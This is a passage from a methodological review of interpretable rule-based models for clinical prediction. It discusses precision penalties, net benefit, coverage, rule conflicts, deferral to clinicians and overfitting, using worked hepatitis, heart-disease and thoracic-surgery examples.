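A more common approach is to set a minimum precision. Parrón Verdasco and García-Cuesta (2024), in *An Interpretable Rule Creation Method for Black-Box Models based on Surrogate Trees*, require 90% or 95% and point out that a higher minimum leaves fewer patients covered. Unlike a penalty on each error, a minimum precision lets a rule's accuracy on easy patients offset its mistakes on harder ones. For example, a rule that is right about 99 of 100 patients might be widened to cover 50 more and be wrong about 14 of them. The wider rule would be right about 135 of 150, which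 is exactly 90%. An algorithm that looks for the widest rule with at least 90% precision would accept it, even though 28% of the new patients get a wrong prediction. With w = 10, the index would fall from 90 to zero, and the solver would keep the narrower rule.

The index is closely related to net benefit, a measure that medical statisticians use to judge whether a prediction model would improve decisions. Net benefit is:

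net benefit = (true positives ÷ N) − (false positives ÷ N) × t ÷ (1 − t)

N is the number of patients. True positives are covered patients who have the predicted outcome, and false positives are covered patients who don't. The threshold t is the probability of the outcome above which a doctor would act. If t is 10%, a doctor would treat someone with an 11% risk but not someone with a 9% risk.

An error adds 1 to Hong and Chen's index as a covered patient and subtracts w, so it lowers the index by w − 1. At w = 10, one error cancels out nine correct predictions. If t is 1 − 1/w, then t ÷ (1 − t) equals w − 1, and the index divided by N is exactly the net benefit. In *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, Hoessly (2026) proves that net benefit is positive exactly when precision is above t, which matches the 90% requirement at w = 10.

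Hoessly's second condition is that a rule must also beat treating everyone, which it does only if the outcome is less common than t among the patients it leaves out. In the prostate example, 26% of the covered men had cancer, compared with 4% of the others, so the rule helps a doctor whose threshold for a biopsy lies between those figures. Such a doctor would accept between about 3 and 26 unnecessary biopsies to find one cancer (1,400 ÷ 489 and 263 ÷ 10, from the original counts). A doctor who would accept more than 26 should biopsy every man in the group, and one who would accept fewer than 3 should biopsy none of them.

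Hoessly also warns that net benefit becomes arbitrary when the threshold does not reflect real harms and benefits. Hong and Chen used w = 10 as their default on all 15 of their datasets, which cover credit applications and illnesses from diabetes to cancer. They give no medical reason for this value and acknowledge that it may be wrong for some of the datasets.

### The hepatitis rule at different prices

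Hong and Chen use the hepatitis table, with 64 training patients and 16 test patients, to show how w affects a rule that predicts survival. They tried every whole-number value of w from 10 down to 2. In the table below, the two columns on survivors and deaths are not from their paper but were calculated from its published counts.

| w | Training data: right / covered | Training precision | Survivors covered, of 53 | Deaths covered, of 11 | Test data: right / covered |
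|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 9 | 38 / 38 | 100% | 38 | 0 | 9 / 9 |
| 8 to 5 | 45 / 46 | 98% | 45 | 1 | 12 / 13 |
| 4 | 48 / 50 | 96% | 48 | 2 | 12 / 13 |
| 3 | 48 / 50 | 96% | 48 | 2 | 13 / 14 |
| 2 | 53 / 59 | 90% | 53 | 6 | 14 / 16 |

The solver changes rules at the values of w that the 1/w condition predicts. Going from 38 patients to 46 adds eight patients and one error, an error share of 1/8, so the wider rule should score higher once w is below 8. At exactly 8 the two rules tie on 38 points, and the solver happened to return the wider one. Going from 46 to 50 adds four patients and one error, so those rules tie at w = 4. The last step adds nine patients and four errors, which raises the score only if w is below 9/4, so the solver returns the widest rule at w = 2 but not at w = 3.

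The rows for w = 4 and w = 3 have identical training results but different test results, so the solver must have found two different rules with the same score, one of which covered an extra test patient. A doctor could not choose between them using the training counts.

The numbers of survivors and deaths come from the last row. At w = 2, the rule covers all 16 test patients and is correct for 14 of them, so the test data must contain 14 survivors and 2 deaths. The whole table has 67 survivors and 13 deaths, which leaves 53 survivors and 11 deaths for the training data, assuming that Hong and Chen used the same split throughout.

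On the training data, the w = 2 rule has a precision of 90%, against a base rate of 83%. It covers every survivor, but also 6 of the 11 patients who died. If a hospital had used the rule to decide who could do without close monitoring, more than half of the deaths would have been among the patients with less monitoring. On the test data, the rule covers everyone, so its precision equals the base rate of 88%, and it wrongly predicts that both of the patients who died would live.

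At w = 10, the rule covers none of the patients who died, in either the training or the test data. It also leaves out 15 of the 53 training survivors, who would have been monitored unnecessarily. For a decision about monitoring, that is probably the better trade-off. Hong and Chen conclude from the sweep that the rules perform strongly on new patients, but a test with only two deaths is weak evidence for that at any setting of w.

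A single summary score can hide how many deaths a rule misses. F1, which is popular in machine learning, combines precision and sensitivity, and for the w = 2 rule on the training data it is 0.95. The same split of patients also gives a rule that predicts death for the five patients left out. All five died, so this rule has a precision of 100%, but it finds only 5 of the 11 deaths, and its F1 is 0.63. Van Calster and colleagues warn against F1 partly because it changes, as it does here, when the two outcomes switch labels.

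### Which error does more harm

A rule that clears low-risk patients needs a different precision from one that flags high-risk patients, even when the disease and the costs are the same. Van Calster and colleagues' main example, the ADNEX model, illustrates this. It estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, which helps surgeons choose between advanced and conservative surgery. A common recommendation is to choose advanced surgery when the probability is 10% or more. Using that threshold implies that missing a cancer is nine times as harmful as performing advanced surgery on a benign tumour.

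A 10% cutoff turns the ADNEX model's output into two opposite if-then rules. Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from the nine-to-one ratio.

| Prediction | Women covered | Precision | What an error means | Precision needed | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant, so advanced surgery | 578 | 72% | Unnecessary advanced surgery | Above 10% | 1.1 |
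| Benign, so conservative surgery | 316 | 94% | A missed cancer | Above 90% | 10 |

Hong and Chen's default of w = 10 happens to suit the second statement. For the first, it would give an index of 578 − 10 × 164, or −1,062, so a search would reject a statement that picks out 414 of the 434 cancers. With w = 1.1, the same statement scores about 396. Its precision of 72% is far above the minimum it has to meet, while the second statement's 94% is only a little above its own minimum.

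The nine-to-one ratio is a judgement. When researchers discussed the threshold with clinicians from several countries, the answers ranged from 5% to 40%. For a rule that predicts a benign tumour, this means w ranges from 20 down to 2.5. Chi and Birbil (2026), in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, deal with such disagreement by training a points-based score on its net benefit across a range of thresholds, with a separate cut-off for each. This works for a score because different doctors can use different cut-offs. A single rule always covers the same patients, so averaging over several thresholds has the same effect as choosing one intermediate value of w.

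Weighted relative accuracy has no term for harm, but using it still implies a choice of w. Algebra shows that it ranks rules exactly as Hong and Chen's index does with w = 1 ÷ (1 − base rate). For the hepatitis training data, w would be 5.8, and the rule that is right about 45 of 46 patients would rank highest. If only 1% of the patients had died, w would be 100, although each death would be just as bad. Van Calster and colleagues make the same objection to the Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), a popular guide for choosing cut-offs. It treats the two kinds of error as if the right threshold were the base rate, which they say is almost never true in medicine.

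*Performance of a simplified HEART score and HEART-GP score* draws on a survey of about 300 general practitioners about this trade-off for acute chest pain. The doctors wanted no more than 50 unnecessary referrals for each case of acute coronary syndrome, a group of emergencies that includes heart attacks. If 50 is the most they would accept, a rule that predicts "no acute coronary syndrome" and keeps patients out of hospital needs w = 51, or a precision above 98%. The default of w = 10 would be far too lenient. According to *Scoring systems for the triage and assessment of short-term cardiovascular risk*, under 10% of American emergency patients with chest pain have the syndrome, so a rule that sent every patient with chest pain home would have a precision above 90% and a positive index at w = 10.

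Doctors more often specify a maximum miss rate. Most emergency clinicians accept a rate below 1%, according to *Scoring systems*, and *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice*, a Dutch survey, found that general practitioners aim for 0.1% to 1.0%. But "miss rate" can mean two things. Suppose that 80 of 1,000 patients have acute coronary syndrome and a rule sends 600 home, including 6 of the 80. The miss rate is 1% of the patients sent home, or 7.5% of the patients with the syndrome. The 1% can be calculated from the rule's precision alone, while the 7.5% also requires the coverage and the base rate.

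Van Calster and colleagues go further and argue against fixing any minimum sensitivity. Requiring a rule to find at least 90% of cancers could imply very different trade-offs between missed cases and unnecessary treatment, depending on the base rate and the specificity, including some trade-offs that no doctor would choose. This is a good reason to set w from the harms rather than from a target miss rate. A hospital would still want to know how many of its sickest patients a rule would send home, because an acceptable average can include more missed heart attacks than its doctors expected.

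## Sets of rules: patients no rule covers and rules that disagree

A single rule makes no prediction for patients it doesn't cover, so researchers usually combine several rules into a rule set. If one rule covers a patient, or several do and they agree, the model uses that prediction. If no rule covers the patient, the model uses a default prediction, and if the rules disagree, it needs a tie-break. Antony and colleagues leave both the default and the tie-break to the user, so their learned rules are not yet a complete model.

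### Why the default comes without a reason

When a rule covers a patient, its prediction comes with findings a doctor can check, such as a normal scan and no coloured vessels. Patients no rule covers get a default prediction, usually the more common outcome, and may have nothing in common except that no rule applied to them.

The fact that no rule covers a patient is sometimes reason enough to give them a default prediction. Under the Ottawa ankle rules, a patient with none of the listed findings gets a kind of default, "no X-ray". The Ottawa team chose the findings to catch every fracture, then counted the fractures among patients who had none of them. How far a default can be trusted depends on such a count, which nobody has published for most learned rule sets.

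Antony and colleagues compared five rule learners on twelve datasets, ten from the UCI archive and two of Alzheimer's patients. Their accuracy figures include patients whom no rule covers, who get the default prediction. A rule set's coverage is the share of patients whom at least one rule covers.

| Rule learner | Heart disease: accuracy | Heart disease: coverage | Twelve tables: mean accuracy | Twelve tables: mean coverage |
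|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antony and colleagues, main method | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Antony and colleagues, faster version | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Interpretable Decision Sets | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| DefragTrees | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| RIPPER | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.31 |

Interpretable Decision Sets and RIPPER have respectable accuracy, but on average about two-thirds of their predictions are defaults, made when no rule applies. Antony and colleagues call this the "high accuracy-low coverage problem". DefragTrees, which condenses a large collection of trees into a few rules, avoids this problem but produces long rules. Its longest rule had ten conditions on average, and 23 on one table.

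The comparison is a little unfair to RIPPER, which learns rules only for the rarer outcome. About 46% of the heart patients have the disease, so a perfect set of rules for heart disease would cover 46% of patients and classify everyone correctly. RIPPER's rules cover 49%, which is close to that. This doesn't explain the low coverage of Interpretable Decision Sets, which can learn rules for both outcomes.

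### Splitting the accuracy in two

A rule set's accuracy is an average over covered and uncovered patients:

A = c × p + (1 − c) × d

A is the overall accuracy, c is the coverage, p is the share of covered patients whom the rule set classifies correctly, and d is the share of uncovered patients for whom the default is correct. Antony and colleagues report A and c but not p, so the table below gives d for several assumed values of p in heart disease.

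| Assumed p | d for Interpretable Decision Sets | d for RIPPER |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 78% |
| 90% | 71% | 68% |
| 95% | 67% | 64% |
| 100% | 63% | 59% |

For a given overall accuracy, the better the rules are, the worse the default must be. If the rules from Interpretable Decision Sets are right 95% of the time, slightly under half of the patients get a prediction that is 95% reliable, and the rest get one that is 67% reliable, against a base rate of 54%. Almost no patient gets a prediction with the advertised 80% reliability. A doctor who knew which group a patient was in would treat the two predictions very differently.

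High coverage can lower precision because the rules must also cover the difficult patients. By the same formula, Antony and colleagues' rules, with 99% coverage and 86% accuracy, must be correct for about 86 or 87% of the patients they cover. Each prediction comes with a reason, but about one in seven is still wrong. A hospital that needs 90% precision would have to reject this rule set as a whole, though it might accept a narrower one that left the difficult patients to a doctor.

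### Getting more patients covered

Antony and colleagues get their high coverage by aiming for it directly, taking the widest remaining rule at each step, subject to the overlap limit. Their lower bound on the result, as a fraction of the best possible coverage, is:

1 − [1 − (1 − β) ÷ (γ × (1 + dβ))]^γ

Here γ is the maximum number of rules and β is the overlap limit. In this formula, d instead means the smallest number of rules in the pool that overlap any one chosen rule by more than β.

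The proof mistakenly applies the overlap limit to all the earlier rules together, when the limit applies only to each pair. A noughts-and-crosses board gives a counterexample. Suppose each of the nine squares holds 33 patients, and eight rules each cover one of the winning lines. Each rule covers 99 patients and shares at most a third of them with any other, which is within a 40% limit. Suppose eight more rules cover 98 patients each, with no overlap at all. The algorithm chooses the eight lines because 99 is more than 98, and it covers 297 patients. The other eight rules would have covered 784, so the algorithm achieves 38% of the possible coverage, less than the 46% the formula guarantees. The 97% coverage that Antony and colleagues measured on test data doesn't depend on the proof, but a user shouldn't rely on the formula for a new table.

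In *Rule-Based Federated Learning for Healthcare*, Wozniak, Sousa and Sniezynski (2026) found a similar spread in coverage on five medical tables. In federated learning, each hospital learns from its own records and shares only the result, which here was a list of rules. The researchers divided each table among two to five simulated hospitals and pooled the rules. They compared RIPPER with two other classic rule learners, PRISM and LEM2.

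| | RIPPER | PRISM | LEM2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean coverage, five tables | 51% | 70% | 96% |
| Coverage, heart disease | 62% | 31% | 99% |
| Average of sensitivity and specificity, heart disease | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Rules, heart disease | 8 | 10 | 52 |

LEM2 covers nearly all patients, but it uses 52 rules where RIPPER uses 8. PRISM gives 69% of the heart patients the default and performs barely better than chance. Wozniak and colleagues defend RIPPER's low coverage on the grounds that its default works well, and they are clearly right about the chronic kidney disease table. RIPPER's rules covered only 27% of those patients, yet sensitivity and specificity averaged 0.98, so the default must have been right for nearly all the others. Coverage alone is therefore a poor test of a rule set. A hospital needs to know the error rate among uncovered patients and whether those errors are missed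 cases or false alarms.

### Two rules, one patient

High coverage also makes conflicts more likely, because rules that cover more patients have more chances to overlap. Antony and colleagues' two example rules for heart disease can conflict. A 50-year-old with no chest pain, a normal scan, no coloured vessels, a resting blood pressure of 120 and a maximum heart rate of 150 meets every condition of both rules. The first, which requires a blood pressure below 127, predicts no heart disease, and the second, which allows a heart rate of up to 159, predicts heart disease.

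Antony and colleagues suggest following the rule with the higher coverage or precision on the training data, or taking a majority vote, which would be tied here at one vote each. Their overlap limit doesn't prevent such cases, because the limits they tried, from 40% to 80%, still allow some overlap and apply equally to rules that agree and rules that disagree.

Wozniak and colleagues apply the first rule that matches a patient, and the order of the pooled rules depends on which hospital's results reached the server first. When matching rules disagree, a slow network connection could therefore change the prediction, which is hard to defend to a patient even if the rules are readable.

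Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, describe a way to find conflicts between rules before applying them to any patient. They use a logic solver, a program that takes a list of statements and either finds values that make them all true or proves that none exist. To test two rules with opposite predictions, they give the solver the conditions of both, plus background facts, such as that anyone over 60 is also over 41. Any solution describes a patient whom both rules would cover.

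The solver would immediately find a patient who meets both heart disease rules, because the rules share no columns. If the second rule also required a blood pressure of 130 or more, the solver would prove that no patient could meet both. One more run, looking for a patient who fails every rule, shows whether the default can ever apply.

Siala and colleagues ran the test on rule sets from two existing programs. In the sets from Orange, a general data-mining program, about 50% of the pairs of rules with opposite predictions could cover the same patient. In the sets from Boomer, which learns rules by boosting, 99% of such pairs could.

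These figures count possible conflicts, many of which may never occur in a clinic. The background facts came from an automatic procedure that relates values within one column. They would include the fact that a patient over 60 is over 41, but not that the air breathed out in the first second can't exceed the total. A counted conflict might therefore apply only to a patient who could not exist. However, checking only the training data would miss a conflict that is absent from those 300 records but may well appear among the next 3,000 patients.

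Siala and colleagues accept that Boomer's rules overlap on purpose, to improve accuracy. Each boosted rule adds to or subtracts from a running total, so two rules that pull in opposite directions are no more contradictory than the plus and minus points in a clinical risk score. Boomer's rule sets averaged 95% accuracy on test data against 71% for Orange's, but the two programs ran on different datasets, so the gap doesn't measure how much the overlaps improve accuracy. Because the rules are added together, no single rule explains a prediction. A doctor would have to add up every rule that applied, and Boomer's sets had 97 rules on average.

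### When a rule is a sufficient reason

Siala and colleagues use a standard from formal logic to judge whether a rule is the reason for a prediction. A set of findings is a sufficient reason if every possible patient with those findings would get the same prediction, whatever their other values. This is stricter than requiring only that the rule cover the patient and match the model's prediction. They prove that a rule's findings meet the standard when the rule conflicts with no other.

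When rules can conflict, the printed rule may not give the full reason for a prediction. Suppose the tie-break favours the heart disease rule. A patient with a normal scan, no coloured vessels and a pressure of 120 may be told "no heart disease, because of these three findings". The 50-year-old described above has the same three findings but is predicted to have heart disease. The full reason for the first patient's prediction must also include something that kept the heart disease rule from applying, such as a maximum heart rate above 159.

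If the rule with the highest training precision always takes precedence, that rule is still a sufficient reason for its prediction, but a rule that others can overrule is not sufficient by itself. With many overlapping rules, working out a complete reason by hand soon becomes impractical. Siala and colleagues cite a proof that this problem is computationally hard in general for ordered lists of rules.

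Even a sufficient reason may contain conditions that make no difference. Some are redundant within a single rule, such as one that requires an age over 60 and also over 41. Others are redundant because of a neighbouring rule. Suppose one rule predicts "no disease" for patients with no coloured vessels and a blood pressure below 127, and another predicts the same for patients with no coloured vessels and a blood pressure of 127 or more. Blood pressure then doesn't affect the prediction for these patients, but a reader would assume that it did, and a clinic might measure it unnecessarily.

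Siala and colleagues found few redundant conditions in the rule sets from Orange and Boomer but many in decision trees, which they treated as rule sets with one rule per path. All 175 classification trees they finished checking from scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, had conditions of the second kind, which made up about a third of all conditions on average. Some trees from a program that searches for the optimal tree also had them, and in those trees the share was about 10%. Anyone who turns a tree into clinical rules should check for redundant conditions first, especially when a condition requires an expensive or unpleasant test.

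### Leaving the answer to someone else

A hospital doesn't have to give uncovered patients a default. It could pass them to a second model or leave them to the clinician.

Parrón Verdasco and García-Cuesta deliberately omit a default prediction for patients no rule covers. They derive their rules from an opaque predictor and prefer to give no explanation where the rules would perform badly. They also offer a version that runs again on the uncovered patients, which raises coverage but adds rules. The opaque predictor could supply predictions for the patients still uncovered, and would probably do better than a fixed default. But then nobody could check the predictions for patients who didn't fit any simple pattern.

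Emergency departments already use a rule set that leaves some patients to the clinician. A European algorithm for suspected heart attacks uses levels of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, measured on arrival and an hour later. One rule directs patients towards discharge and another towards treatment. Patients covered by neither rule enter an "observe zone" for more tests.

In *Identification of patients with suspected NSTE-ACS in the observe zone*, the algorithm ruled out 2,306 of 4,413 patients, ruled in 1,146 and left 961 under observation, so its coverage was 78%. Doctors diagnosed a heart attack in 7.2% of the observed patients, and 5.1% died within a year. A default of "no heart attack" for this group would have been right for 93% of patients but missed all of the roughly 69 heart attacks.

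*Effectiveness of rapid rule-out strategy for acute coronary syndrome*, a study from an Asian emergency department, found that the algorithm left half of the patients in the observe zone, where they had the longest stays. Coverage can evidently vary a great deal between hospitals, and so can the amount of work left for the staff.

### Choosing whom to defer

A rule set defers patients who lack certain findings. Models that output a probability can instead defer patients by confidence, which researchers call selective prediction. The model gives a prediction only if its uncertainty is below a chosen threshold, and otherwise the patient goes to a clinician. Raising the threshold increases coverage and, if the uncertainty estimates are informative, lowers accuracy among the patients who get a prediction.

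Lin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating conformal prediction with machine learning for uncertainty-aware risk stratification*, applied conformal prediction to the Cleveland heart-disease table. The method uses a separate group of patients with known outcomes to set a cut-off on the model's probabilities. For a new patient, it keeps every outcome that passes the cut-off. Lin and colleagues chose the cut-off so that the outcomes kept should include the true one at least 90% of the time. The patient gets a firm answer if only one outcome remains, and the case is uncertain if both do.

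With a random forest as the model, 41 of the 60 test patients got a firm answer, and 39 of those answers were right. An ordinary random forest, which had to answer for every patient, gave the right answer for 51 of the 60. If the two forests agreed on the firm answers, the ordinary forest would have been right for only 12 of the 19 deferred patients (63%), compared with 95% of the others. The deferred patients were harder, as they should be, although 19 is a very small group and the two forests learned from slightly different records.

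The 90% target applies to all patients together, so a method can meet it by doing well on the common outcome and badly on the rare one. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) measured this on 15 tables in which one outcome was much rarer. With a single cut-off, the outcomes kept included the true one for only 30.5% of the rarer group on average. Separate cut-offs for the two outcomes raised this to 92.2%. In medicine the rarer group is often the sick one, so a hospital should insist on separate cut-offs.

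A model's confidence can also be a poor guide to which patients it should pass to a doctor. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, tested models that predict 25 conditions in intensive-care patients from their records and chest X-rays. They scored each model on how well it ranked patients with a condition above those without it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best standard model scored 0.739 on all patients. When it could defer patients to a doctor, its average score over a range of thresholds fell to 0.705. The models were often confident and wrong about the less common conditions, so they kept patients they should have deferred. Training that gave more weight to rare conditions raised the score with deferral to 0.764.

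Deferred patients are sicker in some applications but not in others. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* describes a model that examined images of the digestive tract at a different resolution from its training images. When it answered only for the quarter of cases where its confidence was highest, accuracy rose from 68% to 85%. Most of the gain came from correctly clearing normal images, and the deferred cases, which were left to specialists, contained most of the remaining abnormal ones.

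*Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma* found that deferral worked largely by setting aside scans with small tumours. When 30% of the scans were deferred, the median tumour volume in the deferred scans was 1.9 millilitres. These scans are harder for a model to segment, but the patient's disease is not necessarily worse, since a small tumour may be an early one.

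A patient may also be deferred only because little is on record. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) examined a tool that suggests rare diseases from a patient's recorded findings and flags the suggestions it is confident about. It flagged none of the 217 patients with one or two findings, but 24.6% of those with more than fifteen. Yet its accuracy was 19.4% for the patients with the fewest findings, close to the 24.0% for those with eight to eleven. Patients at a first appointment, or seen by a generalist, would rarely receive a flag. The researchers therefore propose showing every patient's suggestions and withholding only the flag.

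### What happens after the model defers

Researchers who calculate the benefit of deferral usually assume that a clinician who gets no answer will decide as if the model didn't exist. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, with 259 clinicians and written cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or any combination of these. The clinicians chose treatments for three cases alone and then for six with a model. About half of the clinicians saw all of the model's predictions. For the rest, the model withheld the wrong predictions and a few right ones, and displayed a message that it deferred to the clinician.

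The results below are for the diagnoses on which the model was wrong or deferred.

| | No model | Wrong predictions shown | Model defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Deferral removed the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, even though everyone in that group had confirmed that it did not mean this. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had, though the study was too small to test that difference. Tiredness may have contributed, because the cases without a model always came first, but it wouldn't easily explain why only one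 kind of error increased.

The experiment also tested deferral under easier conditions than a hospital would, because the researchers decided which predictions to withhold using the true diagnoses, which a rule set doesn't have. If a rule set shows "heart failure: likely" for one condition and nothing for another that no rule covers, a busy doctor could easily take the blank to mean that the second condition is unlikely. Stating that no rule applied is better than leaving a blank, but the clinicians in this experiment saw an explicit message and still undertreated. A hospital that plans to leave uncovered patients to its doctors therefore has to test both how accurate the rules are when they apply and how doctors decide when the model defers.

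## Whether a rule's precision holds for unseen patients

A rule's precision on its training data is usually higher than its precision on new patients. A learning algorithm compares many candidate rules and keeps the one with the best figures, but some rules have good figures on the training data only by chance, and these tend to do worse on new patients.

### Why the best of many rules looks too good

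Suppose each of Antony and colleagues' 1,328 candidate rules for heart disease had a true precision of 80% and covered 20 training patients. The chance that such a rule is right about all 20 is 0.8²⁰, or 1.2%, so about 15 of the 1,328 would be right about all their training patients. An algorithm that selects the most precise rule would pick one of those 15 and report its precision as 100%, but the rule would be right only 80% of the time on new patients.

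Rules selected for high precision in training tend to be less precise on new patients, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. Obregon examined it in RuleCOSI+, a program that condenses large collections of decision trees into short lists of rules. Over 70% of its rules had a stated probability of exactly 100%, because they had made no mistakes in training. Among rules that applied to fewer than ten held-back patients, the stated probability was about 20 percentage points higher than the share who had the predicted outcome. Selection may not explain the whole gap, since a stated probability of 100% can be wrong only by being too high, and Obregon did not test the cause separately.

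One table in that study has 90 patients whose warts were treated with liquid nitrogen. The first rule predicts success for patients aged 50 or under who were treated within about eight months. It was right about all 33 patients it covered in training, but only 6 of the 7 it covered in the test. Another rule, with three conditions, predicts failure. It was right about all 22 patients it covered in training and 6 of the 8 it covered in the test.

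A standard correction adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which turns 33 of 33 into 34 of 35, or 97%. It corrects for the small number of patients but not for the number of rules the algorithm tried.

Shortness is a fair reason to expect a rule to hold for unseen patients if somebody wrote the rule down in advance, but a much weaker one if a search selected it. A rule with two conditions has little room to memorise its training data. However, even a small table allows thousands of such rules, and the more of them a search tries, the more likely it is to find one that looks precise by chance.

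It is less clear how much harm a more thorough search does. *Integrating Learning from Examples into the Search for Diagnostic Policies* (2011) describes a search for the best sequence of diagnostic tests. After 350 steps, further searching made results on new cases worse, and the policy that was optimal for the training data did badly. By contrast, *bsnsing* (2022) cites a 2010 study by Rijnbeek and Kors, who searched every short rule and found that this did not always produce flukes. This may be because their program allowed longer rules only while results on separate validation data kept improving.

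### Heart disease: an exact search against a quick one

Hong and Chen ran their exact solver and a quick greedy tree on the same ten splits of the heart disease table. Both methods produced rules with two conditions. The solver started from the greedy tree's rule, so it could not do worse than that rule on the training data. The last two rows below are calculated from their published averages.

| Average over ten splits | Exact search: training | Exact search: test | Greedy tree: training | Greedy tree: test |
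|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 97.9% | 80.0% | 92.6% | 94.4% |
| Coverage | 16.5% | 18.0% | 26.9% | 25.0% |
| Patients covered | 39 of 237 | 11 of 60 | 64 of 237 | 15 of 60 |
| Wrong predictions | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

The fall from 97.9% to 80.0% comes to only about two errors per split. If the training precision had held, the solver's rule would have made an error in just one split out of every four or five. The greedy tree's rise from 92.6% to 94.4% must be luck, since there is no reason for a rule to do better on patients it was not fitted to.

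In a single split, the difference between two errors in 11 patients and one error in 15 would not be meaningful. Ten splits make it more believable, but all ten test sets come from the same 297 people, so they are not independent.

Hong and Chen suggest that their penalty of w = 10 pushed the solver towards a narrow group of patients that did not represent the whole table. That is plausible and fits the winner's curse, because a small group is more likely than a large one to be nearly free of errors by luck. But even with a lower penalty, the solver would return whichever rule looked best on the training data.

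The solver's average precision was lower on test data than on training data in all 15 tables, with a median fall of five points. In training, the solver beat the greedy tree on 13 tables and tied on two. On test data, it won on eight, lost on six and tied on one. Its total lead in the volume-impurity index was 238 points in training. The test sets are a quarter of the size, so the lead would have been about 60 points if it had carried over in full, but it was 23. Exact search therefore still seems worth doing, but much of its gain in training does not carry over to test data.

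### Thoracic surgery: a strong training result with nothing behind it

On the thoracic surgery data, the solver's rule had a training precision of 94.9% and a coverage of 26.4%, so it applied to about 99 of 376 patients and was correct for about 94 of them. The rule must predict survival, because only about 56 of the training patients died.

The rule looks useful in training, where about 5 of the 99 patients it covered died, compared with about 15 expected among 99 patients picked at random. On the test data, its precision barely beat the base rate. It covered about 23 patients per split, of whom 3.3 died on average, compared with about 3.5 expected among 23 picked at random.

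Luck can easily produce the training result. The chance that 99 random training patients include five deaths or fewer is only about 1 in 1,900, but there are many possible rules. If each of the table's three numerical columns allows 50 cut-offs, and a condition can require a value above or below the cut-off, there are 30,000 rules that combine conditions from two of these columns. If a fifth of them cover roughly 99 patients each, about three on average would include five deaths or fewer even if none of the columns were related to survival. The 13 categorical columns allow many more rules.

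PRISM's figures in this table look far better, with 100% precision on both training and test data. The method keeps adding conditions until a rule makes no training errors, so the training figure is little evidence of how the rule will do on new patients. Its best rule covered only four or five test patients per split. Because 85% of all patients survive, four or five chosen at random would all survive about half the time. Luck is a less likely explanation for perfect precision on all ten splits, although the splits reuse the same patients. Even if the pattern is real, the rule covers only one patient in 20.

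Averages over such small groups can also understate precision. The greedy tree's test precision on this table was 52.1%, but its index implies about one error among six covered patients per split. The most likely explanation is that some of its rules covered no test patients and Hong and Chen counted precision as zero in those splits.

### How much nine out of nine proves

At w = 10, the hepatitis rule was right about all nine test patients it covered. The lower end of the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval is the precision at which a result this good would occur only 2.5% of the time. For a rule that makes no errors on n patients, the lower end is 0.025^(1/n), which is 66% for nine patients. A rule that is wrong about one patient in three could therefore occasionally be right about all nine.

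When a rule makes errors, the calculation needs a statistics program. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) gives the lower end of the interval for c correct predictions out of n as a quantile of the beta distribution with parameters c and n − c + 1. Here are the intervals for the results above, with the averages rounded to whole patients.

| Test result | Right / covered | Precision | 95% interval |
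|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis, exact search | 9 / 9 | 100% | 66% to 100% |
| Warts, first rule | 6 / 7 | 86% | 42% to 99.6% |
| Heart disease, exact search, typical split | 9 / 11 | 82% | 48% to 98% |
| Heart disease, greedy tree, typical split | 14 / 15 | 93% | 68% to 99.8% |
| Thoracic surgery, exact search, typical split | 20 / 23 | 87% | 66% to 97% |
| Thoracic surgery, PRISM, typical split | 5 / 5 | 100% | 48% to 100% |

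None of these results comes close to establishing a precision of 90%. For the lower end of its interval to reach 95%, a rule must be correct for all of 72 patients, or for 109 of 110. A rule that sends patients with chest pain home must be correct for at least 183 patients without an error, because the general practitioners' own trade-off implied a required precision above 98%.

Some papers give lower numbers because they define the bound differently. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* gives 58 patients for 95%, using a Bayesian method and allowing a 5% chance of error on one side instead of 2.5% on each.

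### Why the interval fails on training data

The confidence interval for a rule's precision is valid only if the rule was fixed before anyone looked at the outcomes. The algorithm used the training outcomes to choose the rule, so an interval computed from the training data is too optimistic.

In a typical split from Hong and Chen's results, the solver's heart disease rule was right for 38 of 39 training patients, which would give an interval from 87% to 99.9%. Its average test precision was 80.0%. For thoracic surgery, 94 of 99 would give an interval from 89% to 98%, and the test precision was 85.5%. Both test figures are below the intervals that were supposed to contain the true precision.

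One can correct for the search by dividing the permitted chance of error by the number of candidate rules. With 1,328 candidates, a rule would have to classify at least 213 training patients, all correctly, for the lower end of its confidence interval to reach 95%. The heart disease table has only about 160 patients without the disease and fewer with it, so no rule could pass. Even this correction would be too lenient for Antony and colleagues' candidates, because it assumes a list drawn up in advance, and theirs came from trees fitted to the same patients.

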